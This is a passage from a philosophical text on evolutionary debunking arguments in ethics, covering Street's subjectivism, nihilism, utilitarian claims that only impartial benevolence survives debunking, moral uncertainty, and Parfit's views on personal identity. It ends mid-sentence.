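Most debunkers assume realism for the sake of argument, but Vavova's argument in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* does not, so a subjectivist cannot dismiss it by rejecting realism. Its central premise, which she calls Gap, is that true moral beliefs and adaptive moral beliefs do not always coincide. Hardly anyone would deny this. Having as many babies as possible might spread a person's genes, but nobody thinks it is a duty. Caring for one's children is both right and adaptive, but being adaptive is not what makes it right. So if selection shaped our moral beliefs, and selection favours whatever spreads genes, many of those beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

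Subjectivists can accept Gap as readily as realists can. The values the father would hold after reflection would surely differ from those that would give him the most grandchildren, so selection may have left him with judgements he would abandon if he thought harder.

Vavova does not think the argument should make anyone a sceptic, because the problem she raised in 2014 also applies to Gap. Debunkers have no grounds for Gap unless they allow some moral assumptions, and if they do, people can use those assumptions to correct their mistakes.

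Vavova tests this against a man who wants to know who the nineteenth US president was and draws a name from a hat containing the names of all 45 presidents. He seems able to tell that he will probably be wrong without knowing anything about presidents. Vavova answers that he does know something relevant, because he knows that nothing guides his hand towards the right name and that the draw doesn't determine who was president. A debunker needs a similar reason to think that what is adaptive has no connection with what is right, and Vavova thinks that only moral assumptions could supply one.

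Realists and debunkers disagree about whether a realist may rely on any moral beliefs at this point. A subjectivist does not beg the question when she uses some of her values to correct others, because her own values set the standard. Street's comparison with contaminated tools therefore does not apply to her. But she can't dismiss every causal explanation of her judgements, because if one leads her to see that a judgement would not survive reflection, it counts against that judgement by her own standard.

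### Caring where values come from

The causes of a subjectivist's values can also matter because she cares where her values come from. Kahane quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who recommends asking whether an intuition is a product of one's upbringing or rests merely on society's authority. A realist asks this to find out whether the intuition is likely to be true, while a subjectivist might ask because she wants to live by values that are her own.

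Suppose a woman discovers that the leaders of her religious community deliberately conditioned her for years to be devoted to it. If she values independence of mind, she has a reason to distance herself from the community, and a subjectivist should recognise this reason because it depends on something she values. She may lose few other values if she objects only to manipulation, but if she objects to every value that began by accident, she will lose nearly all of them, including her dislike of accidental values, since nobody chooses the attitudes they start with.

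Most people would probably stop well short of that. The case is harder for subjectivists if the conditioning worked so well that the woman would endorse her devotion after any amount of reflection. Outsiders can use their own standards to condemn the leaders, but on Street's version of constructivism the woman has good reason to stay.

### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Street accepts much stranger consequences in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The title refers to a man Parfit invented to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

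Many people share Parfit's reaction. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay about whether a highly intelligent mind could have any goal, argues that a fully rational hedonist would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Chappell (2009) reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Street thinks the case is stranger than it looks. If the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, and on Monday he has to plot to make sure his Tuesday self goes through with the agony. Chappell thinks there is a better way to interpret the case.

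Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". They make no errors of fact or logic and their values fit together perfectly, but the values are bizarre or horrible. One spends his life counting blades of grass. Another is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people. Street's constructivism implies that Caligula has reason to torture people, because his judgement that he does would survive reflection. According to a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), she answers the obvious objection by separating moral reasons from reasons overall. We can still call what he does immoral, but it does not follow that he has any reason to stop.

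Street had already defended something similar about pain in 2006. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a new drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. If pain is simply the sensation, a realist has to say that this contented patient has a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person feeling it is inclined to avoid it, then the badness of pain depends partly on that person's attitude. This challenges Skarsaune and other realists who start from the value of pleasure and the badness of pain.

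Some constructivists hope to show that a coherent Caligula is impossible. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything at all is committed to certain moral judgements. Street denies this. She thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on the particular values that person started with.

Street also uses the eccentrics to argue against realism. If there were an independent truth about value, she says, we would probably be as bad at recognising it as Caligula and the grass-counter, since each of us would hold one ticket in an enormous lottery. Chappell (2011), in *Moral Lottery*, objects that we give every lottery ticket the same chance only because we know how lotteries work, and that we have no such reason to give every possible system of values the same chance of being true. This is a fair reply, although Caligula could also use it to defend giving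 his own system a high chance.

Subjectivism lets people keep their values, but it doesn't guarantee that others will come to share them. Suppose the father argues with a utilitarian who thinks that parents should treat all children alike. If both are realists, each can think that the other has missed something that better reasoning might reveal. If both are subjectivists, each may be right about what he himself has reason to do, and further thought may never bring them together. Realism doesn't guarantee agreement either, since some people might never find the truth, but a realist can at least explain why agreement would be worth hoping for. Under subjectivism, people with similar evolved natures and upbringings might still agree. A separate problem is that even one person's idealised selves might disagree with one another.

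### Values that depend on being objective

Some people value things partly because they think those things matter objectively. Someone who campaigns against torture may believe that torture would matter even if she and everyone else stopped caring about it. If she becomes a subjectivist, she has to accept that her reasons depend on her own attitudes. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, finds it weird that the moral quality of an assault should depend on what somebody in another time and place thinks instead of on the attacker and the victim, though he concedes that there is something to Street's point about why our attitudes are on track. A campaigner who shares his reaction may stop caring about torture in the same way, and so lose a value that subjectivism was supposed to protect.

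The error theorist J. L. Mackie thought that this could happen. Error theory is nihilism about morality alone, the view that moral judgements are claims about objective facts and that there are no such facts. Mackie wrote that losing a belief in objective values can cause "a decay of subjective concern and sense of purpose", at least for a while, though he thought the loss was no good reason to stop caring.

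Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* describes how R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, responded to a young Swiss guest who had read Camus and despaired because nothing mattered. Hare explained that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and got his guest to admit that he was concerned about many things. Parfit thought Hare had misunderstood the word. In Parfit's view, to say something matters is to say that it matters objectively, and some things do. The title of a 2016 collection of replies to Parfit, *Does Anything Really Matter?*, refers to his claim that nihilism follows if there are no objective truths about value.

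Kahane points out that Hare and Parfit might each be half right. If Hare is right that nothing matters objectively, and Parfit is right that to matter is to matter objectively, then nothing matters. Subjectivists are safe from this kind of nihilism only if they are right about what people mean when they talk about value.

### Would nihilism change how people live?

Most people have abandoned talk of witches because it is mistaken. Error theorists think moral talk is mistaken too, but most of them advise against abandoning it. Mackie thought there was a real point in maintaining morality. Jonas Olson recommends that people accept error theory in the seminar room and keep their moral beliefs everywhere else, while Joyce recommends treating morality as a useful fiction. Bart Streumer thinks the question will not arise, because nobody can believe an error theory that covers all reasons. Such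 a theory implies that there is no reason to believe it, and in his view we cannot believe what we think we have no reason to believe. Kahane doubts that we cannot do this, since some people seem to believe in God without thinking that their reasons support the belief.

All this advice assumes that something besides morality is worth having, such as cooperation or a pleasant life. For someone who thinks that nothing matters, morality can't be useful, because nothing can. She can't have a reason to despair either, because, as Kahane observes, if nothing matters, then it doesn't matter that nothing matters.

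Kahane nevertheless thinks that believing in nihilism would change people a great deal. Someone who comes to believe that there are no witches stops believing that a particular woman is a witch, and someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will likewise stop believing that suffering or friendship matters. People also tend to stop caring about things they come to think worthless. A keen bird-watcher who decides that bird-watching is pointless will probably give it up. A sincere nihilist would therefore lose many of her concerns, including her long-term plans and moral ideals, though Kahane expects her to keep animal drives such as hunger and the aversion to pain. He also mentions a neurological condition in which patients can think and speak but do almost nothing. One who recovered explained that "Nothing mattered." These patients had severe brain damage, and Kahane does not claim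 that a philosophical argument would have the same effect.

Error theorists seem to live much as other people do, which looks like evidence against his prediction. He replies that most of them think only morality is an illusion, and that a philosopher can sincerely assert a view without believing it. He adds that nihilists who have lost all motivation are unlikely to publish papers about it. These replies are reasonable, but they make the prediction very difficult to test.

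The prediction is also more convincing for some concerns than for others. Bird-watching may well depend on a belief that it is worthwhile. A father's love for his daughter probably does not, since chimpanzees look after their young without holding any theory about value. If so, he might keep putting her first even after he stopped believing that he ought to.

Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if there are truths about value and we know many of them, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Someone who thinks there are no such truths may then face much the same practical question as everyone else. Kahane would answer that a nihilist might stop asking what to do.

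### Choosing while unsure whether anything matters

Few people are certain that nihilism is true, and Jacob Ross argues that someone who only suspects it may assume it is false when deciding what to do. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing matters and a 10% chance that she ought to save a drowning child. Nihilism gives her no reason to walk past, so she can act on the 10% chance and save the child.

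MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, replies that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. This could happen if a person ignores any theory that doesn't compare the options in front of her. Suppose one theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, a third ranks C above A, and none compares any other pair. She will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

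MacAskill also sees a problem for people who handle moral uncertainty by calculating expected value, which means multiplying an option's value under each theory by that theory's probability and adding the results. Nihilism assigns options no value at all, not even zero, so one term is missing and there is no total. Even a small probability of nihilism therefore seems enough to spoil the calculation, which is why he calls nihilism infectious.

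Kahane's own practical argument is about what to believe. He compares four possibilities:

| | If nothing matters | If some things matter |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that some things matter | Neither good nor bad | She can respond to what matters |
| She believes that nothing matters | Neither good nor bad | She stops caring about things that deserve it |

Kahane concludes that we have practical reasons to avoid believing in nihilism, because the belief could do harm only if nihilism is false and could do no good if it is true. He thinks we even have reasons not to investigate whether it is true.

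This argument assumes that our beliefs about what matters are roughly right. If they were wildly wrong, acting on them might do more harm than doing nothing. Kahane thinks it is enough if they are somewhat more likely than not to be roughly right. A realist who accepts Street's account of evolution and has no good reply to the dilemma can't justify even that assumption. Kahane notes that Street would tell such a person to give up realism, which would remove the difficulty. But that doesn't help someone who also agrees with Parfit about what "matters" means, because for that person giving up realism leads to nihilism.

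## Does debunking leave only impartial benevolence?

Street's argument covers every value, but a selective debunker uses the same kind of argument against only some moral beliefs. If a single principle survived, people who began with very different moralities would all have reason to accept it, and debunking would produce convergence. Several utilitarians think one principle does survive.

### The case for a single survivor

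Greene and Singer's argument about the footbridge shows at most that people should distrust their reluctance to push. To support utilitarianism, they must also show that evolution did not produce the utilitarian's own intuitions. In *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2019) reconstructs Singer as answering that natural selection cannot explain the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, because caring about strangers' deaths did not help our ancestors reproduce. Greene relies more on psychology. According to Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, he attributes typical deontological judgements to a fast, emotional system whose rules of thumb evolved for life in small groups and are unreliable in modern conditions. He thinks utilitarianism is the most plausible theory left once people stop trusting those judgements.

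Egoism is another rival to utilitarianism. Sidgwick thought reflection supported universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". But he thought it equally rational for people to aim only at their own good. If a woman can save two strangers only by giving up her own life, she cannot follow both principles, and Sidgwick found no rational way to choose between them. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason, and *The Methods of Ethics* ends without solving it.

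De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution provides the solution. In their view, a person has good grounds for trusting a moral intuition if it meets three conditions:

- After careful reflection, she finds it self-evident.
- Other careful thinkers have reached it independently.
- It has no plausible explanation as the outcome of evolution or some other off-track process.

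They argue that egoism fails the last condition, because people who put themselves first were more likely to survive. They say the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers fails it too. Impartial benevolence seems to meet it, because anyone who acted on the principle would spend food and effort on strangers and leave fewer descendants. They quote Richard Dawkins, who wrote that ideas such as universal love "simply do not make evolutionary sense". They also cite Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who think selection can favour traits that benefit whole groups, but expect it to produce kindness within groups and hostility between them.

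If selection does not explain why people believe in impartial benevolence, something else must. De Lazari-Radek and Singer credit reason. They suggest that selection favoured reasoning because it solved practical problems, and that humans may not have been able to evolve this ability without also becoming able to do advanced physics and recognise moral truths. Their argument is close to FitzPatrick's point about algebraic topology, but applied to a single principle. They cite versions of the Golden Rule in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Hinduism and Buddhism as evidence that careful thinkers agree.

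### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants these claims about evolution for the sake of argument but replies that they still defeat utilitarianism. Impartial benevolence implies that everyone's good counts equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that without a theory of well-being the principle is "empty of content". Utilitarians usually add that pleasure is good and pain is bad. But the belief that pain is bad has an evolutionary explanation if any evaluative belief does, so it fails the same condition that egoism failed. Street remarks that a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

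De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if no theory of well-being can escape debunking, this shows only that debunking gives none of them an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to a dispute among cult members about why their leader is so great. If they discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should not resume the argument, because they have no reason left to think him great at all.

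Some beliefs about well-being may survive debunking, since not all of them would have helped our ancestors. Kahane gives as examples the views that the good life consists in ascetic contemplation, in celibate communion with God, or in an aesthetic ideal that might even involve reveling in pain. A utilitarian who held the first view might think a famine was bad only because it interrupted people's contemplation. Singer's best-known arguments, about famine relief and the treatment of animals, depend by contrast on the belief that suffering is bad.

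A utilitarian might deny that selection explains this belief. But Kahane points out that the evolutionary explanation of partiality needs it. A father who favoured his daughter but thought injuries were good for her would not have helped her survive, so selection must have favoured partial concern together with some view of what is good for people. Other ways of saving the belief also help the father who puts his daughter first:

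| Defence of the belief that pain is bad | The father's parallel defence |
|---|---|
| Evolution pushed us towards it, but reason independently supports it. | Reason independently supports special duties to one's children. |
| We may rely on our deepest convictions when answering a debunker. | His conviction about his daughter is one of his deepest. |
| Realism is false, so an off-track cause does not matter. | The evolutionary cause of his love does not matter either. |

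Giving up realism would be especially awkward for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who set out to defend objective ethics. It would also make impartial benevolence harder to defend, because on views like Street's the principle would have to follow from people's attitudes, which are mostly partial. Kahane thinks many people would rather give up impartial benevolence than the belief that pain is bad. He concludes that utilitarians should stop using evolutionary debunking arguments.

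### Rescuing the badness of pain

Kahane argues that a person can tell by introspection that she is in pain and what the pain is like, but that it is a further question whether she can also tell that the pain is bad. He is answering the objection that nobody needs a theory to know that pain is bad, because anyone in pain can feel that it is.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, offers a different account of how the belief that pain is bad arose. An animal that already hates pain will avoid it, so it would gain little from also having this belief. The hatred is what needs explaining. Kahane and Street assume that injury has always hurt, and that selection removed the animals that didn't mind the pain. Bramble suggests that the earliest animals may have hated pain before injury caused any. Random mutations then made injury painful for some of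 them, and these animals survived better because they took more care. If so, selection explains why a broken leg hurts but not why animals hate pain. A realist can say that they hate it because it really is bad, and that even a simple creature can notice this.

Bramble also considers whether pain and the hatred of it evolved together, as a general alarm that used few resources. He replies that almost any feeling could then have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred by its nature. This reply is the weakest step in his argument. An alarm that seemed easy to ignore would have been less useful, so a debunker would expect pain to seem worth hating. The patients Street describes, who no longer mind the sensation, are also evidence against awfulness being part of pain. Bramble also has no independent evidence that the hatred came first. If he did, he would have a real answer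 to Kahane, because it is hard to imagine a similar history for parental love.

In *Evolution and Utilitarianism*, Jaquet (2018) accepts that selection shaped our attitudes to pain but argues that this is not a problem for utilitarians. He proposes combining an objective principle, that everyone's well-being matters equally, with a subjective account of well-being such as the desire theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Pain would then be bad for someone because she wants it to stop. Jaquet can therefore use the subjectivist's defence, but only for the question of what is good for each person.

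Kahane thought that, after beliefs about pleasure and pain, the belief that it is good to satisfy our desires was probably the next easiest to explain by evolution. Cosker-Rowland gives two reasons to doubt this. People are already disposed to pursue what they want, so believing they have reason to would not make them pursue it any harder. People also want things that do nothing for their families. In Bernard Williams's version of the story, for example, the painter Gauguin neglected his wife and children for his art. Selection would therefore have done little to favor a belief that people have reason to satisfy all their desires.

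Jaquet's reply is more promising, but a utilitarian who adopts it has to count whatever people happen to want, including Caligula's wish to torture people. The only reason not to satisfy that wish would be that his victims' wishes outweigh it. A defender of partiality may also ask why a person's good can depend on attitudes if what she ought to do cannot. Jaquet argues that treating the two differently is not ad hoc.

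### Where impartial benevolence might come from

Kahane grants, for the sake of argument, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's assumption that evolution undermines egoism and spares benevolence, but he doubts it. Egoists think that people have reason to promote *only* their own good. In a small, close-knit community, an egoist would have made a poor parent and an unwelcome neighbour, so selection may better explain why most people reject egoism than why some accept it. Crisp (2025), in another paper called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, agrees that selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, not pure egoism or pure impartiality. He adds that even if a bias towards ourselves was useful, that alone doesn't discredit egoism, just as the usefulness of mathematical ability doesn't discredit 7 + 5 = 12. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism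 of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, concludes that debunking arguments undermine either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither, which leaves Sidgwick's problem unsolved. These objections defend egoism well against debunking, but they do less to defend the belief that parents should favour their own children, which kin selection explains quite well.

Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity*, questions what the lack of a direct evolutionary explanation for the belief in impartial benevolence would prove. If the belief is a by-product of our ability to reason, that already explains why people hold it, without our needing to add that they hold it because it is true. The idea that reason comes as a package shows how humans could have gained an ability to recognise moral truths, not that they did.

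Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers a more specific explanation of impartial benevolence, but first disputes that careful thinkers in different traditions agree about it. The versions of the Golden Rule that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite mention other people but not animals, and most ask only that we not do to others what we would dislike. In the Gospels, Jesus teaches love for one's enemies but also promises that God will cast sinners into a furnace. Most rabbinic commentators took the neighbour in "love your neighbour" to be a fellow Jew. The Confucian philosopher Mencius called Mozi a beast for teaching equal concern for everyone. Crisp agrees that the principles in these traditions are mostly very far from utilitarian impartiality.

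According to Cofnas, Jeremy Bentham was the first to state the principle explicitly, in England in 1780, and those who have accepted it since are mainly English-speaking philosophers. Cofnas thinks several off-track processes could have led them to it. Empathy evolved to make people help relatives and partners, but animals and strangers can trigger it too. People also become more open to outsiders when they feel safe, and after winning the Seven Years' War in 1763 Britain was exceptionally secure, growing richer and trading heavily with foreigners. Philosophers then tried to make their judgements consistent. If they felt for people of other races, they needed a reason to treat those people worse than their own, and some asked the same question about other species. Bentham noted that an adult horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, and concluded that what matters is whether a creature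 can suffer. Cofnas argues that making judgements consistent does not bring anyone closer to the truth if the feelings behind them are unreliable. Kahane's example about counting grass made the same point.

This explanation fits Bentham better than Mozi, who lived in a period of frequent wars. Cofnas attributes Mozi's impartiality to his belief in an impartial Heaven, which is reasonable, but a theory that allows several routes to the same belief is hard to test. Cofnas admits that he has shown only how the belief *could* have arisen. He thinks this is enough, because if ordinary causes could have produced a belief, we should not assume that moral facts beyond the natural world produced it. In the same way, he argues, a plausible neurological explanation of near-death visions undermines a belief in heaven that rests on them, even though scientists have not confirmed it.

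### Selective debunking without a winner

Cosker-Rowland sets a stricter standard for debunking than Cofnas and, like Vavova, does not treat the mere possibility of error as a reason to give up a belief. On this standard, we should give up a belief because of its cause only if we have good reason to think that the cause actually operated and would have led us to the belief even if it were false. For example, jurors with fingerprints, DNA and eyewitnesses would convict even if conspirators had planted all the evidence, but this possibility does not undermine their verdict because they have no reason to believe in a conspiracy.

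On this standard, Cofnas's account does not undermine impartial benevolence unless there is good reason to think the account is true. But the same standard protects beliefs that utilitarians reject. If selection never gave people direct concern for strangers, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer claim, then it does not explain the intuition that assaulting a stranger is wrong whatever the benefits, so deontologists can keep that intuition. Cosker-Rowland also thinks that some people believe all reasons depend on desires on grounds that evolution does not explain, and their view can resemble egoism. The utilitarian argument therefore fails to eliminate either of utilitarianism's main rivals, deontology and egoism.

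Selective debunking may still undermine narrower beliefs. Cosker-Rowland's examples are the beliefs that we should keep promises or punish wrongdoers even when no good will come of it. Groups whose members believed these things would have cooperated better whether or not the beliefs were true. Kumar and May also favour narrow arguments. They think sweeping ones face a dilemma, because influences that clearly distort moral judgement, such as the order in which two cases are presented, usually have only small effects, while it is usually unclear whether influences with large effects distort it at all. They think debunkers do better with something like racial bias. If researchers found that it affected judgements of how blameworthy a defendant is, those judgements would lose support, but most of morality would stay as it was.

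### Acting on partial confidence

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, think Kahane treats debunking as too all-or-nothing. Nobody can be sure that a debunking argument is sound, so a good one should make us less confident in a belief but need not make us abandon it.

In Mogensen and MacAskill's example, a villain will electrocute two people unless a woman electrocutes a third. She is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a deontological theory on which it is wrong to harm one person intentionally to save two. Mogensen and MacAskill score each option under each theory. Under deontology, electrocuting scores 5 and refusing scores 25, and under utilitarianism the scores are reversed. They compare the options' expected scores, using her confidence in each theory as its probability. If she is 70% confident in deontology, electrocuting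 gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 11 and refusing gets 19, so she should refuse. If a debunking argument reduces her confidence in deontology to 30%, electrocuting gets 19 and refusing gets 11, so she should electrocute the third person.

She then hears Kahane's argument, and her confidence that pain is bad falls to 30%. If pain is neither good nor bad, it makes no difference what she does, so both options score 15:

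| | Her confidence | Electrocute | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology, pain is bad | 30% × 30% = 9% | 5 | 25 |
| Utilitarianism, pain is bad | 70% × 30% = 21% | 25 | 5 |
| Deontology, pain is indifferent | 30% × 70% = 21% | 15 | 15 |
| Utilitarianism, pain is indifferent | 70% × 70% = 49% | 15 | 15 |
| **Expected score** | | **16.2** | **13.8** |

Electrocuting still scores higher. Doubts about whether pain is bad reduce its lead from 8 points to 2.4, but it stays ahead as long as she has any confidence that pain is bad, because neither option is better if pain is neither good nor bad. This resembles Ross's reason for ignoring nihilism. MacAskill criticised Ross's argument but later helped develop a theory of moral uncertainty on which nihilism makes no practical difference unless a person is certain of it.

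The result can change if some wrongs are harmless. Many deontologists would object to electrocuting someone without consent even if it did no harm. Mogensen and MacAskill represent this by changing the scores for the case where deontology is true and pain is indifferent to 10 for electrocuting and 20 for refusing. If she is 30% confident that pain is bad, electrocuting still scores higher, at 15.15 to 14.85. If her confidence falls to 10%, electrocuting scores 14.05 and refusing scores 15.95. With these scores, refusing comes out ahead once her confidence that pain is bad drops below 3/11, or about 27%. The more she doubts that pain matters, the less reason utilitarianism gives her to electrocute anyone, while the deontological objection remains.

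Mogensen and MacAskill acknowledge that small differences in the numbers can change the verdict in cases like this. But they point out that many disputes between utilitarians and their opponents concern only how to weigh harms and benefits to different people. Some deontologists, for example, let each person give extra weight to her own well-being. If nothing affects anyone's well-being, such disputes disappear, so doubts about pain favour neither side.

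The calculations also assume that the probability that pain is bad does not depend on which moral theory is true. Mogensen and MacAskill assume this for simplicity, but Kahane's dilemma gives a reason to doubt it. If he is right, the arguments against deontology and against the badness of pain succeed or fail together. Suppose the woman is 70% confident that they succeed. If they do, she treats pain as indifferent and gives deontology only about a 13% chance. If they fail, she is sure that pain is bad and 70% confident in deontology, as she was at the start. Overall, she is still 30% confident in deontology and 30% confident that pain is bad. But if pain is bad, deontology is now the more likely theory, so the scores in the table swap to 13.8 for electrocuting and 16.2 for refusing. The answer to Kahane therefore works only if the arguments against deontology have a good chance of succeeding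 while those against the badness of pain fail. Bramble and Jaquet each try to explain how that could happen.

Selection would never have favoured bizarre views such as the view that pain is good, but Mogensen and MacAskill do not think the woman should take them more seriously for that reason. People see no value in having an odd number of hairs on their left shin, and this needs no evolutionary explanation because it is the default view without a reason to think otherwise. Likewise, someone who loses confidence that pain is bad should mostly move towards thinking it neutral. Mogensen and MacAskill add that utilitarianism could gain support even if evolution discredits it too, because its rivals stay closer to our evolved intuitions and so should lose more. That may be true of special duties to one's children, but Cosker-Rowland's example of assaulting a stranger suggests that it is not true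 of everything deontologists believe.

### How much people would agree

Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, people who accept impartial benevolence could still disagree about what is good for anyone. A utilitarian who thinks only pleasure is good would want to offer everyone Nozick's experience machine, but one who thinks people should get what they want would not offer it to those who want a real life. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also concede that other completely impartial moralities may resist debunking equally well. Some of these might give extra weight to the people who are worst off.

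The argument would also leave many people free to carry on as before. It gives the subjectivist father no reason to stop putting his daughter first. Hauskeller argues that someone who wants to survive can rationally go on putting her own good first, even if she no longer believes that she objectively ought to. If so, people might come to agree about what is objectively right and still live very differently.

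Those who did change their lives would converge on a demanding principle that few people now follow. They would have to give up many beliefs that most people regard as central to morality, such as the belief that parents have special duties to their children. Their values would converge through radical extension, but would also erode considerably. Kahane finds it odd to expect that removing every trace of evolution from ethics would leave exactly the theory that some philosophers already held.

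Crisp thinks that convergence in ethics looks as distant now as it did a century ago, and that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement. But he has moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's position. He used to defend something like Sidgwick's dualism, and he now finds egoism less secure than the principle that, other things being equal, there is reason to produce the greatest happiness. He imagines visiting one planet where people throw away happiness for no reason and another where people give no special weight to their own good. The first group seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality. His doubts about egoism come partly from evolutionary arguments and partly from Derek Parfit's arguments that there may be no lasting self whose interests an egoist could put first.

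## What follows for values if there is no lasting self and no free will

In his arguments about the self, Parfit tries to change people's beliefs about the world rather than their moral principles, and he does not rely on claims about what caused anyone's beliefs. A change in belief can alter what someone does even when their principles stay the same. For example, a widow who pays for prayers to shorten her husband's time in purgatory will stop paying if she ceases to believe in purgatory, though she still thinks she should spare him suffering when she can. Some philosophers think many ordinary values depend in the same way on a lasting self or on free will, and that people have neither in the form they imagine.

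### Teletransportation, replacement and division

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that scans him on Earth, destroys his body and radios the details to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and still has that morning's shaving cut on his lip. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, and others think he has died and a replica has taken his place. Years later, a new scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he has only days to live. He talks over a video link to his replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit denies that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death, though it is natural to think so.

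In another case, surgeons replace some proportion of Parfit's cells with exact duplicates. He survives if they replace none, and if they replace all, the result is the same as teletransportation. Anyone who thinks teletransportation is death must believe that, somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. No test could find that point, because the patient would wake up believing he was Parfit either way. People who think a perfect replica would be Parfit face a similar problem in a series of cases where the new cells are less and less like his, ending with a replica of Greta Garbo.

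Parfit concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer. Someone who knew which cells the surgeons were going to replace would know everything that was going to happen. Similarly, if you replace half the components of an audio system, whether you still have the same system is only a question about words. This is reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person's existence over time consists only in bodily and psychological connections, with no further fact. Parfit follows Hume in comparing people to nations and political parties. When a party splits in two, nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about which half is really the old party.

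Parfit also uses a case of division to argue that it is not very important to go on being the same person. People have survived strokes that destroyed half the brain, so he would presumably survive if surgeons destroyed one half of his brain and moved the other into a new body. If they instead moved each half into a different body, two people would wake up, each related to Parfit exactly as the single survivor would have been. They could not both be him, since they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. So he would be neither, yet neither would lack anything that the single survivor had. Since "Two does not equal zero," as Parfit puts it, double survival can hardly be as bad as death.

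What matters, then, is each survivor's relation to the original person. This relation consists of psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and psychological continuity (overlapping chains of those links). Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees.

Parfit thinks that souls might have existed and that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in them, but he finds no such evidence. He admits that he believes his conclusion only when he is reflecting. At some other level he expects always to have doubts, just as someone looking down from a skyscraper feels afraid while knowing that he is safe.

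### From the self to self-interest, death, desert and fairness

Parfit considers two views about what reductionism does to a person's concern for their own future:

- *The Extreme Claim.* Only a deep further fact could give people a reason for special concern about their own future. There is no such fact, so they have no such reason.
- *The Moderate Claim.* Psychological connectedness and continuity give people a reason for special concern.

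According to the Extreme Claim, a person still has some reason to prevent their own pain next year, but usually no more than they have to prevent a stranger's. Parfit thinks both claims are defensible and that nobody has found an argument that refutes either.

Parfit does think he can refute the theory that it is always irrational to act against one's own interests. That theory requires equal concern for every part of one's future. A woman who will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years is closely connected to herself tomorrow and much less so to herself in forty years. If connectedness is one of her reasons to care about her future, it cannot be irrational for her to care less when the connection is weaker. So a boy who takes up smoking, knowing that it may kill him painfully in fifty years, may not be irrational. Parfit instead calls the act morally wrong, because the boy's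 future self resembles another person who cannot yet object, and we should not do to such a person what it would be wrong to do to anyone else. This also strengthens the case for stopping the boy by force.

Parfit notes that natural selection would favour special concern for one's own future, and that such concern would therefore persist even if people decided it was unjustified. He treats this explanation as neutral on whether the concern is justified, except that it rules out arguing that the concern must be justified because everybody has it. Parfit uses evolution much more cautiously here than Singer does in his argument against deontology.

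Reductionism also changed Parfit's attitude to death. His life had seemed to him like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, but when he changed his view, the walls disappeared and other people seemed closer. He could now think of his death as the fact that no future experiences would be related in certain ways to his present ones, which seemed less bad than "I shall be dead". Going over the arguments could briefly "stun" his concern for his own future, but he remained much more concerned about himself than about a stranger. He accepted that others may find the same conclusion disturbing.

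Views about desert can also be extreme or moderate. On the extreme view, only the deep further fact could make someone deserve punishment for a past crime, and since there is no such fact, nobody does. Parfit finds this defensible but not compelling. He thinks it more plausible that people deserve less punishment as their connections to the person who committed the crime weaken. His example is a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty, and who may no longer deserve any punishment.

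Parfit says much the same about promises. In his example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit great estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he changes his mind and tells her he releases her from the promise. She may feel that he can't, because she made it to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists.

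The effects on fairness are more complicated. Critics such as John Rawls object that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, since only the total of benefits and burdens matters to it and not who receives them. Parfit argues that reductionism affects principles of fair distribution in two opposite ways:

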